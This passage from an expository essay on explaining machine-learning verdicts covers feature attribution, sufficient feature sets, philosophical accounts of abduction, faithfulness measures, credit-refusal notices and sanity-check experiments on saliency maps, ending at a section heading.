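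Létoffé and colleagues also compared the two tools' feature rankings on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. They measured the overlap of the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1 and concluded that there was essentially no correlation. That conclusion is too strong for the smaller datasets. The average overlap was 0.84 on a flower dataset with four features, but it was 0.05 on an insurance dataset with 85 features and zero on the digits. The disagreement counts against SHAP only if nuSHAP's values are right, and nuSHAP checked only a sample of inputs in these experiments.

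### What the guarantee costs

To confirm that a set of features is enough for a verdict, a program has to show that every input matching the actual one on that set gets the same verdict. If 30 yes/no features lie outside the set, there are more than a billion such inputs. Logical solvers can often avoid checking them one by one, and there are fast algorithms for some simpler models, such as decision trees. However, *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* describes finding sufficient sets as intractable for most models in common use.

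Marques-Silva and colleagues don't expect exact checking to scale to large models, especially since nuSHAP needs a great many checks for each verdict. They instead check against a sample, such as the training data, and treat a set of features as enough if every sampled input that matches the actual one on that set gets the same verdict. This is fast, but the guarantee covers only the sample. Suppose the sample for "both" contains (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0) but not (1, 0). The only sampled input with x₁ = 1 is then (1, 1), so x₁ appears to be enough for a "yes", even though (1, 0) gets a "no".

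For images, sufficient sets can also be too large to be useful. Létoffé and colleagues point out that reversing sets are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the verdict. Suppose a picture contains 300 separate groups of pixels, and changing any one group can change the verdict. Every sufficient set must then include at least one pixel from each group, or at least 300 in total. A network that is easy to fool in many places therefore has only large sufficient sets, and a person learns little from seeing hundreds of scattered pixels.

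Sets can be smaller if they don't have to guarantee the verdict. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) studies sets that make the verdict probable but not certain. In "both", for example, fixing x₁ at 1 gives a "yes" for one of the two possible values of x₂, so {1} has a precision of 0.5. The user has to choose an acceptable precision and the distribution of inputs used to measure it.

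The choice of inputs matters for exact guarantees too, since many combinations of features never occur. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring constraints between features can greatly increase the number of redundant sufficient sets. Suppose that in "either", x₁ records that an applicant is an adult and x₂ that she has a mortgage, and only adults have mortgages. Then {1} explains every real case that {2} explains, as well as others. Cooper and Amgoud compare explanations by the cases they cover, so they can discard redundant ones like {2}. Formal feature attribution would then give 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, instead of 0.5 to each.

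Excluding impossible inputs isn't always right, though. If the two inputs always had the same value in practice, either one would be enough for a "yes" in "both" as well, and the two networks would have identical sufficient sets. That may suit someone who cares only about real applicants, but an engineer who wants to know what happens when a field contains an error needs the original sets.

### From evidence to a hypothesis

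In logic, an abduction problem consists of a theory, a list of hypotheses and an observation. A solution is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, implies the observation. Létoffé and colleagues show that sufficient sets fit this pattern, where the theory is the model, the observation is the verdict, and each hypothesis states that one feature has its actual value.

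But anyone who has the input already knows that all these hypotheses are true, whereas a doctor who wonders which disease caused a rash has to infer from the rash which hypothesis is true.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used "abduction" for reasoning of the doctor's kind. Someone observes a surprising fact that would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. In Peirce's later work, abduction is only the first step of an inquiry, and the inquirer then derives predictions from the hypothesis and tests them. In 1965 Gilbert Harman proposed a stronger form, "inference to the best explanation", in which we may infer that a hypothesis is true if it would explain the evidence better than any rival. Lipton's standard book on this kind of inference distinguishes the likeliest explanation, which is the most probable, from the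 loveliest, which would give the most understanding if it were true. Lipton argues that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness.

That is risky with saliency maps. Suppose a network labels a photograph "horse", and the map highlights a corner that contains the photographer's watermark. It would be satisfying to conclude that the network relies on the watermark, because that would account for both the map and the verdict in a few words. Several other hypotheses would also account for the map:

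- The network relies on the grass behind the watermark.
- The attribution method highlights sharp edges, whatever the network does with them.
- The map comes from a single logit, and something that affects every logit equally has produced the highlight.

The map is evidence for or against these hypotheses, but it doesn't explain the verdict, because the network didn't use the map to reach it. If the watermark hypothesis is true, we can explain the verdict without mentioning the map, by saying that the photograph has a watermark and that the network tends to return "horse" when it detects one.

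A model known to be a weighted sum is a partial exception. The attribution to a feature may be one of the terms the model adds up, and citing that term is part of explaining the score. But the term is explanatory because of the formula. A person who sees the same number without knowing that the model is a sum still has to work out what it means.

Determining whether the network relies on the watermark or the grass requires a test for which the two hypotheses predict different results. Replacing the watermark with more grass should lower the "horse" score if the network relies on the watermark, but not if it relies on the grass. Pasting the watermark onto a picture of a car should raise the "horse" score only if the network relies on the watermark. Re-examining the original map can't help, because both hypotheses already account for it.

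### Boge and Mosig's demand for tests

Boge and Mosig similarly think that the outputs of explanation methods can help people reach an explanation when combined with background knowledge, but are not typically explanations themselves. They add that any explanation reached this way should lead to falsifiable predictions.

They spell this out with a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains new evidence E:

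( P(H | E) − P(H | not E) ) / ( P(H | E) + P(H | not E) ).

The measure runs from −1, when H would perfectly explain the absence of E, to 1, when H perfectly explains E. A good test gives a value close to 1 for one hypothesis and close to −1 for its rival. Suppose the watermark and grass hypotheses are equally probable at first. Let E be the result that replacing the watermark changes the verdict. The probability of E is 0.95 if the network relies on the watermark and 0.05 if it relies on the grass. The probability of the watermark hypothesis then rises from 0.5 to 0.95 if E occurs and falls to 0.05 if it doesn't. The measure is therefore 0.9 for the watermark hypothesis and −0.9 for the grass hypothesis.

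Boge and Mosig's own cases show how hard it is to find a test that separates the right hypotheses. In one, researchers trained a network to recognise tumours in images of tissue and produced maps of the regions that mattered most. The network may have learned to find cancerous cells, or it may have been responding to bright pixels. The researchers stained the tissue to locate the tumours independently, and the results were consistent with the highlighted regions. This is good evidence that the maps pick out tumours, but if tumours also tend to look bright in these images, both hypotheses predict the match. Changing the brightness of the image without changing the cells' shapes would better test what the network relies on.

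A case from pharmacology is stronger. Researchers trained models to predict which compounds act on two target proteins instead of one. Shapley values highlighted groups of atoms that together formed caffeine. If the models were using caffeine as a sign of dual action, they should misclassify compounds that contain caffeine but act on only one target. They misclassified nearly all of these compounds. The errors are strong evidence that the models relied on caffeine, because an accurate model wouldn't have made them.

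The researchers also found an earlier study of different caffeine-based molecules that did act on both targets. Boge and Mosig conclude that dual action is connected to caffeine. This second hypothesis is about chemistry, not the models, and the evidence for it is weaker. They note that a further test would alter the caffeine part of a molecule, or compare varied compounds with and without it.

Looking for counterexamples can also improve an explanation. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues treat explanations of models as conjectures to criticise. They examined an existing explanation of a network that predicts the course of bowel cancer, which said the network gives high scores to tissue with signs of aggressive tumours. After trying to falsify it, they tentatively added healthy gland formation to the features it said the network scores highly, though this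 fits badly with the others.

### When several methods agree

Testing every hypothesis takes work, and it is tempting to trust a result when several attribution methods agree on it. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, set out conditions for doing so. Explanatory robustness requires different methods with the same goal to give matching explanations of the same verdict:

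d( X(z), φ(X̂(z)) ) < ε.

Here z is an input with its verdict, X and X̂ are the explanations from two methods, and φ converts one explanation into the format of the other. After conversion, the distance d between the explanations must be below a tolerance ε, which depends on the context. Each method must also give different explanations for clearly different cases, since otherwise the two may agree regardless of the case.

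Schuster and Boge recognise that several methods can agree and all be wrong, so they want each method to pass a check first, which they call explanation method robustness. To pass, a method should give similar explanations of similar cases or models, and different explanations of different ones.

The small networks show why the demand for difference matters. Integrated Gradients and single-baseline Shapley values agree exactly on each network at (1, 1), but this agreement means little because neither method distinguishes the two networks. Gradients and single-feature removal also agree with each other, but their values differ from the first pair's, so a vote among the four methods would end in a tie.

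The demand for similarity is more questionable. Nearly identical people can need opposite advice, as Fokkema and colleagues' example showed, and a method that advises both correctly may fail this demand. Schuster and Boge would then regard its explanations as unreliable. One could choose the tolerances to allow for such cases, but only by knowing in advance where the model's behaviour requires it.

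### How often would the test be wrong?

Even a well-chosen test can give the wrong answer, and popular attribution methods do little to help people judge how often. LIME and SHAP typically output a list of numbers with no estimate of how much the numbers would vary with a new random sample, or how far from the input they remain reliable.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a claim has good evidence only if it has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. For the watermark, this means measuring how often the verdict changes when one covers random patches of the same size. Suppose the hypothesis that the network relies on the watermark has a prior probability of 0.5, and that covering the watermark would change the verdict 90 per cent of the time if the hypothesis were true. If covering random patches changes the verdict 30 per cent of the time, a change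 after covering the watermark raises the probability of the hypothesis only to 0.75. If covering random patches changes it 1 per cent of the time, the same result raises the probability to about 0.99.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear attribution methods are not guaranteed to do better than guessing, so reading an attribution can't in general be a severe test. A severe test requires experiments on the model.

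Readers also need to know which error a reported rate describes. In Marques-Silva and colleagues' experiments, nuSHAP was set to produce estimates within 0.0015 of the exact value with 98.5 per cent probability. This limits the error in estimating a Shapley value for the chosen sample. It doesn't measure how often the sample misses an input that would show that a supposedly sufficient set is insufficient.

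### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen objects that the best available explanation may be only the best of a bad lot. People can compare only the hypotheses they have thought of, and the true one may not be among them.

The watermark example is vulnerable to this. Suppose a third hypothesis is that the network responds to any text in the corner of a picture. It also predicts with a probability of 0.95 that replacing the watermark will change the verdict. If all three hypotheses are equally probable at first, the result raises the watermark and text hypotheses to only about 0.49 each. The earlier figure of 0.95 depended on there being only two hypotheses. Using more attribution methods wouldn't reveal the omission, because they could all correctly highlight the same corner.

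Someone could paste in different words to separate these two hypotheses, but there may always be a fourth hypothesis. The objection therefore has force against broad claims about what a network has learned, but much less against a narrow claim, such as that replacing this watermark with grass changes the verdict on this photograph. The only alternative is that the verdict stays the same, and running the network once on the edited photograph shows which is true.

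With the two small networks, one can check all four 0/1 inputs, which leaves no hypothesis about how the verdict depends on them untested. Sufficient sets offer the same security for larger models when a program can compute them exactly. For a network that classifies photographs, people can usually test only the hypotheses they think of. They may establish that the watermark changed a verdict without finding out whether other text would have done the same.

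## What it means for an attribution to be faithful

Covering a watermark tests one claim about one photograph. Researchers need a more general standard, which they call faithfulness, to judge whether an attribution as a whole describes the model accurately.

### Faithful or merely plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. They separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. For example, a second model trained to imitate human-written explanations will probably produce ones that sound sensible, but nothing ensures that they reflect the original model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in court, where a judge could take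 it for the real basis of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

They conclude that people's opinions of an explanation can't measure its faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model. Nor is it evidence of faithfulness that users perform better with an explanation. A tool could highlight random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

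In practice, too, an attribution method can do better on one property and worse on the other. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) collected seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. On film reviews, they compared LIME with attention weights, the numbers a network uses to decide how much to draw on each word. Attention weights better matched the words people had marked, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But deleting the words LIME ranked highest lowered the model's probability for its verdict by 0.187 on average, against 0.129 for attention weights.

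Nobody has an agreed way to compare an explanation with a model's whole computation, so researchers test for properties that they expect faithful explanations to have. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind these tests, and examples from earlier sections count against each of them:

- **Models that make the same predictions work in the same way.** Two of the ReLU networks above return the same score on every input but compute it differently.
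- **A model works similarly on similar inputs that get similar outputs.** Two nearly identical people, both rejected, may need to move in opposite directions to be accepted.
- **Parts of the input contribute independently.** In "either" and "both", the effect of x₁ depends on x₂.

Tests based on similar inputs often add a little noise to an image and check that the attribution hardly changes. But a changed attribution may correctly reflect a change in the network's behaviour. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Robustness* that barely visible noise made a network misclassify about half the copies of one image. A method that returned the same attribution for every input would also pass such a test.

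### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

Most measures of faithfulness change the input and record what happens to the score. DeYoung and colleagues use two such measures for explanations that name a set R of important features:

- sufficiency gap = f(x) − f(x with only the features in R)
- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the features in R)

Here f is the probability the model gives to the class it chose. A good explanation should have a small sufficiency gap, because the named features alone should keep f about as high as the full input does. It should also have high comprehensiveness, because removing those features should lower f a lot.

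For the two small networks at (1, 1), with 0 in place of any removed feature, the results are:

| Features named | Measure | "Either" | "Both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | Sufficiency gap | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | Comprehensiveness | 1 | 1 |

Naming x₁ gets the best possible mark for sufficiency and the worst for comprehensiveness in "either", where x₁ is enough for the verdict but not needed. The marks are reversed in "both", where x₁ is needed but not enough, so neither measure is mistaken.

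An explanation that names every feature scores perfectly on both measures if the model gives the empty input a score of 0 and the actual input a score of 1. The measures are therefore useful only with a limit on how many features an explanation may name. DeYoung and colleagues turn an attribution into a set by taking its highest-ranked words, up to the average number that people marked in that dataset. They also average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

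A sufficiency gap of zero is a much weaker guarantee than a logically sufficient set provides, because it covers only one altered input rather than every permitted one.

Infidelity uses the numbers in an attribution and not only their order. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the average, over random changes to the input, of

( Σ Iᵢφᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²,

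where Iᵢ is the amount subtracted from feature i. The sum is the drop in score that the attribution predicts, and the square bracket is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better. The attribution here is a rate per unit of change, but for the small networks this makes no difference because each input falls by 1.

For the attribution (0.5, 0.5), the predicted drop from removing one feature is 0.5. The actual drop is 0 in "either" and 1 in "both", so the squared error is 0.25 in each. The gradients do better on this test but worse when both features are removed:

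| Attribution | Error when one feature goes | Error when both go |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), in either network | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gradient (0, 0), in "either" | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient (1, 1), in "both" | 0 | 1 |

No pair of numbers predicts all these drops correctly for either network. If removing x₁, removing x₂ and removing both are equally likely, the lowest possible infidelity is 1/9 for each network. The attribution that achieves it is (1/3, 1/3) for "either" and (2/3, 2/3) for "both".

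Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar methods each minimise infidelity for some choice of changes. The researcher's choice of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best. Gradients are best for tiny changes to one feature at a time, single-feature removal is best for setting one feature to zero, and Shapley values are best for removing random groups of features with particular weights. If the only change moves every feature to its baseline, any complete method has zero infidelity, however it divides the credit.

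### What a measure has to specify

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these three measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In their example, a model scores 20 on an input with four features, and removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compare three attributions, using the two highest-ranked features for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

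| Attribution | Infidelity (low) | Sufficiency gap (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution is best on one measure. The model isn't an especially strange one, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

Shanklin and colleagues write measures of this kind in a common form:

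faithfulness = A[ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν.

The distribution ν determines which altered inputs to compare with the actual one. The rule ℓ defines what counts as agreement between the explanation and the model in each comparison ω, and A combines the results into one number. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, with the input that lacks the named features, and counts a large drop in the model's score as agreement. Infidelity uses many comparisons and counts a small squared error as agreement, and A takes the average. Shanklin and colleagues express eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

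Shanklin and colleagues then ask why the measures differ. People might disagree about what faithfulness is, or they might be measuring the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a third answer, that everyone wants the explanation to be accurate, but this requirement alone doesn't specify ν, ℓ or A. Someone who lists features may mean that the verdict depends on them or that they are sufficient for it, and we need to know which before we can check the list for accuracy.

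The argument convincingly explains the difference between sufficiency and comprehensiveness. It is less convincing as an account of all disagreement about faithfulness, because the framework covers only measures that compare a model's scores on different inputs. The eight measures all do this partly because Shanklin and colleagues selected for it. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the process that produced the prediction, and comparing scores cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same function by different steps. Someone who wants to know about those steps has a different idea of faithfulness, which can't be measured by choosing ν, ℓ and A more carefully.

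### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting in which people use an explanation can settle some of the open choices. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require the notice to give the "principal reasons" for the refusal.

Under the official interpretation of the regulation, the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so the notice has to be faithful to the model and not to the applicant's true ability to repay. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice doesn't have to contain numbers.

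Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed choosing the reasons by grouping related features into factors, such as credit history, and using Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among those factors. The notice would list the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be someone close to the standard for approval, since the notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her. It is also meant to show her where she fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers allow such a reference, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor. A notice based on that profile could name a factor on which the applicant was already good enough. The official interpretation partly supports a reference near the cut-off, because one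 of its two example methods compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. But the other compares her with the average of all applicants, so the purpose of the notice supports this choice more clearly than the wording does.

The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that interact. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the score for refusal, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If an applicant's score was 3.5 above the cut-off and the record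 of her credit use was wrong, fixing that error alone would get her the loan, but the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Here too, sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank different notices first. Keeping only missed payments and recent applications retains 5.5 of the 9.5 points, more than any other pair, so the notice listing them has the smallest sufficiency gap. A notice listing missed payments and one of the interacting factors scores best on comprehensiveness, because replacing those two removes 7 points.

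Looking at single changes doesn't fully solve the problem, because when either of two bad factors is enough for a penalty, neither gets any credit, as in the "either" network. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a notice should treat joint effects. A lender could partly avoid this difficulty by stating that two factors counted only in combination, but the notice would then need more than a ranked list.

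### Inputs unlike any in training

These measures all remove features, which may leave an input unlike anything in the model's training data, such as a photograph with grey squares or a sentence with half its words missing. A drop in accuracy could then come from the strangeness of the altered input rather than from the lost information, a problem raised in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

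Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that for a single trained model there is no such ambiguity, because replacing the features is what changed the score. They object instead that an importance score can partly reflect chance, when people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose someone trains a language model to classify single words as positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with a blank symbol. The training data never contained the blank, so the model's score for it depends largely on things like the random weights it started with.

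The proposed remedy is to add copies of the training texts with random words removed, so that the models become familiar with such inputs. Average accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, and the models handled missing words much better. On a dataset of sentence pairs, a random search for small sets of important words had found sets with an average sufficiency gap of −1.5 points, which means that the original models were more confident with most of the text missing. After the new training, the gap was 15.4 points. Apparently, it had been too easy to find a few words that looked sufficient for the original models. But if a bank has already used the original model to refuse someone, it can't explain that refusal by retraining the model and explaining the new one.

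*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR removes the pixels in each image that an attribution method ranks highest, trains new networks on the altered images and measures their accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels carried information that the networks couldn't get from the remaining pixels.

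ROAR makes the altered images familiar by training new networks on them, but it then tests those networks instead of the original. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the result reflects which features matter in the dataset more than how the particular model behaves. Suppose x₁ and x₂ always have the same value in the data, and the "both" network supplies the labels. A new network trained without x₁ can predict every label from x₂. ROAR would then show no drop in accuracy from removing x₁, although the original network changes its verdict when x₁ is 0.

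The positions of the removed pixels can also reveal the answer. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a task of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method highlights the object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole on the same side, and a new network can learn to answer from the hole's position. They tested this on small photographs of ten kinds of object. A network given only the positions of the removed pixels reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full images.

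Their own test, ROAD, replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removed pixels hard to detect. They ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a fixed replacement colour and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. With ROAD's replacement, the correlation was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without it. ROAD can therefore test the original network, in under 1 per cent of the computing time that retraining requires.

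However, more consistent rankings aren't necessarily more accurate. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that blurring a saliency map usually improves its ROAD result, even though blurring uses only the map and so can't add information about the network. ROAD also relies on neighbouring pixels being alike, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this restricts it to images.

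### The breast MRI study

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen measured how much the choice of replacement affects results in medicine in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026). They trained a transformer, a network that divides a scan into patches and uses attention to combine them, to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They removed patches in the order given by each saliency method and recorded the network's confidence after each 5 per cent of patches. A lower average means confidence fell faster, which counts in the method's favour.

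They covered patches with black or white, filled them with the scan's lowest intensity, or used attention masking, which excludes a patch from the network's computation. These are some of the averages for the 116 test scans:

| Order of removal | Black | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
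| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

All three methods clearly beat a random order with attention masking, but with black patches they do about as well as random, and HiResCAM does slightly worse. A hospital that tested HiResCAM with black patches might reject it as useless, while one that used attention masking might not.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. The evidence for this is weak for the top two methods, because their order changes but the differences are well within the margin of error. There is much stronger evidence that the gap between the methods and a random order changes. They prefer attention masking partly because it separates the methods more clearly, but a test can do that and still rank them wrongly. A stronger reason is that it doesn't change the intensities of the remaining patches or add artificial ones.

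The study also illustrates the difference between faithfulness and plausibility. In its example of a malignant case, every map for the malignant class highlights the lesion, and Grad-CAM's is the most diffuse. A doctor might well prefer a sharper map, but Grad-CAM was among the best methods in the removal tests. The study tested one network on one task, and the network was right only 57 per cent of the time, so the ranking may not carry over to other systems.

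### Necessary but not sufficient

On Hempel's and Woodward's accounts, explanatory statements must be true, or at least approximately true. Faithfulness is therefore necessary in this sense, because an attribution that misdescribes what the model did can't explain the verdict, even if it persuades people or helps them work.

An explanation has to be right about whatever the person asked, but it doesn't have to score well on every measure. "x₁ was enough for this verdict" is true of "either", even though its comprehensiveness is 0. Jacovi and Goldberg regard perfect faithfulness as unattainable, because an explanation shorter than the model leaves something out and will be wrong about some inputs. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. How much a deliberately simplified account can leave out and still explain is a separate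 question.

A faithful explanation may still tell people nothing they can use. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg discuss systems with two parts. A selector picks some words from a text, and a predictor receives only those words and gives the verdict. Many researchers call the selected words a faithful explanation, since the predictor had no other input. But the selector could pick words near the beginning for one class and near the end for another, and the predictor could learn to infer the verdict from their positions. Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict such systems' verdicts from the positions alone. On news stories with four possible topics, they succeeded up to 42 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. This doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions, but the usual definition of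 faithfulness would allow it.

The selected words can mislead even when they are ordinary evidence. In another of their examples, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed" that it was so short. The selector treats "Iran" as a sign of a negative review but passes on only "disappointed", because it has learned to imitate the words people choose as evidence. The predictor sees only that word and returns "negative", but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" in the review would have changed the verdict.

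Jacovi and Goldberg propose that the model instead reach its verdict on the full text first. A selector then looks for words that get the same verdict by themselves, and the model checks that they do. This prevents the selector from deciding the verdict. People can correctly read the chosen words as evidence for the verdict, but they can't assume that it depended on those words. If "disappointed" alone gets a negative verdict, the system could still present that word and leave out "Iran".

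## What experiments show about faithfulness

To test a saliency method, researchers need to know something about the model that they didn't learn from the method itself. Some destroy what a network has learned and see whether the saliency maps change. Others train a network so that it has to rely on a feature they chose, then check whether the maps highlight it. Methods often do worse in these tests than one would expect from their formal properties, but nearly every experiment has drawn serious criticism.

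### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some popular saliency methods produce maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks places where brightness changes sharply. An edge detector can outline a bird without using a classifier, so the similarity suggests that a saliency map can look sensible whatever the network has learned.

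The main test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, from the output down to the input. By the end the network has lost everything it learned, so its saliency map of the same picture should look quite different. The paper applies this test to Inception v3, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection, and to smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

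Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test, but guided backpropagation failed. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, which makes the maps cleaner. Its maps, and maps that combined it with Grad-CAM, hardly changed no matter how many layers had random weights.

The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether one keeps the signs of the attributions. In one map, the shape of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. With the signs included, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The shape remains visible because Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. If the baseline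 is black, the black background of a handwritten digit gets zero attribution from any network, so the digit stands out.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on digit images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about digits, yet guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit. Maps from plain gradients and SmoothGrad differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels.

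Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that these tasks make it too easy for a saliency method to fail. Each picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and so may a map for a random network that responds to any visible shape. The two maps would then match, and the method would fail the test, even if it worked perfectly.

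Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from a random network's. In one task, each picture showed an object from one group of classes, such as an espresso, beside an object from another, such as a baboon, and only the first group determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. This is good evidence that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but weaker evidence that it does so reliably, because they judged a small number of maps by eye.

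Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, make two further objections. The first is that noise passes these checks easily. They prove that a common measure of similarity between maps reaches its lowest expected values when the maps are unrelated, so a method that returned random noise would score very well. Plain gradient maps of ReLU networks look rather like noise, which may be partly why they pass.

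The second is that randomising only the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, and a faithful map should ignore the lake both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, even the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated, because the network also copies signals past each layer. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did clearly better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. Several of these researchers had helped to develop LRP, which does badly in the randomisation test, but readers can check the argument about the lake for themselves.

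That argument doesn't cover the case where every layer has random weights, and guided backpropagation failed there too. Yona and Greenfeld's explanation is more likely for that result. The test can still catch a method that ignores the network on every task. Passing it is weak evidence that a method is faithful, since Integrated Gradients can pass and still give the "either" and "both" networks the same attributions.

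### Removing pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* used a test called ROAR to evaluate 18 versions of saliency methods on three large sets of photographs. The researchers replaced the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels in every picture with an average colour, then trained five new networks on each altered set.

Photographs contain a lot of redundant information. New networks trained on ImageNet pictures with 90 per cent of the pixels removed at random still classified 63.5 per cent of such pictures correctly, against 76.7 per cent for intact pictures. A network trained only on intact pictures classified just 0.5 per cent of the damaged ones correctly. Most of that drop therefore came from the damaged pictures being unlike the ones the network was trained on, so a removal test without retraining can be very misleading.

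Removing the pixels that plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation ranked highest did less damage than removing random pixels, on all three datasets and at every level of removal. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, was no better. But two variants of it did far better than random. One squares the values before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance.

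The shape of the removed area has a large effect by itself, and the successful methods removed whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels. The results therefore don't establish that the squared version finds the important pixels and the ordinary version doesn't. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* compares two kinds of random removal on photographs of birds. Accuracy was 71 per cent when half the pixels were removed at random, and 28 per cent when half the picture was removed as a single rectangle in a random position. Neither choice used any information about a network, but the rectangle would look like a much better saliency method.

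The same work also found that blurring a map helped very consistently. Two kinds of smoothing improved the ROAR result in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons, and the ROAD result in 76 and 78.

This casts doubt on some good results as well as bad ones. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), newly trained networks lost no accuracy until 70 per cent of the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or a version of SHAP were removed. Grad-CAM did much better, but its maps are also very smooth. When the researchers smoothed the maps from their own method, it caught up with Grad-CAM. ROAR is therefore a poor way to rank methods, both because smoothing can improve a method's score and because Rong and colleagues found that new networks used the shape of the removed region to predict the class. ROAR did show that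 attractive maps can do worse than chance on a reasonable-sounding test.

### Planting a known cause

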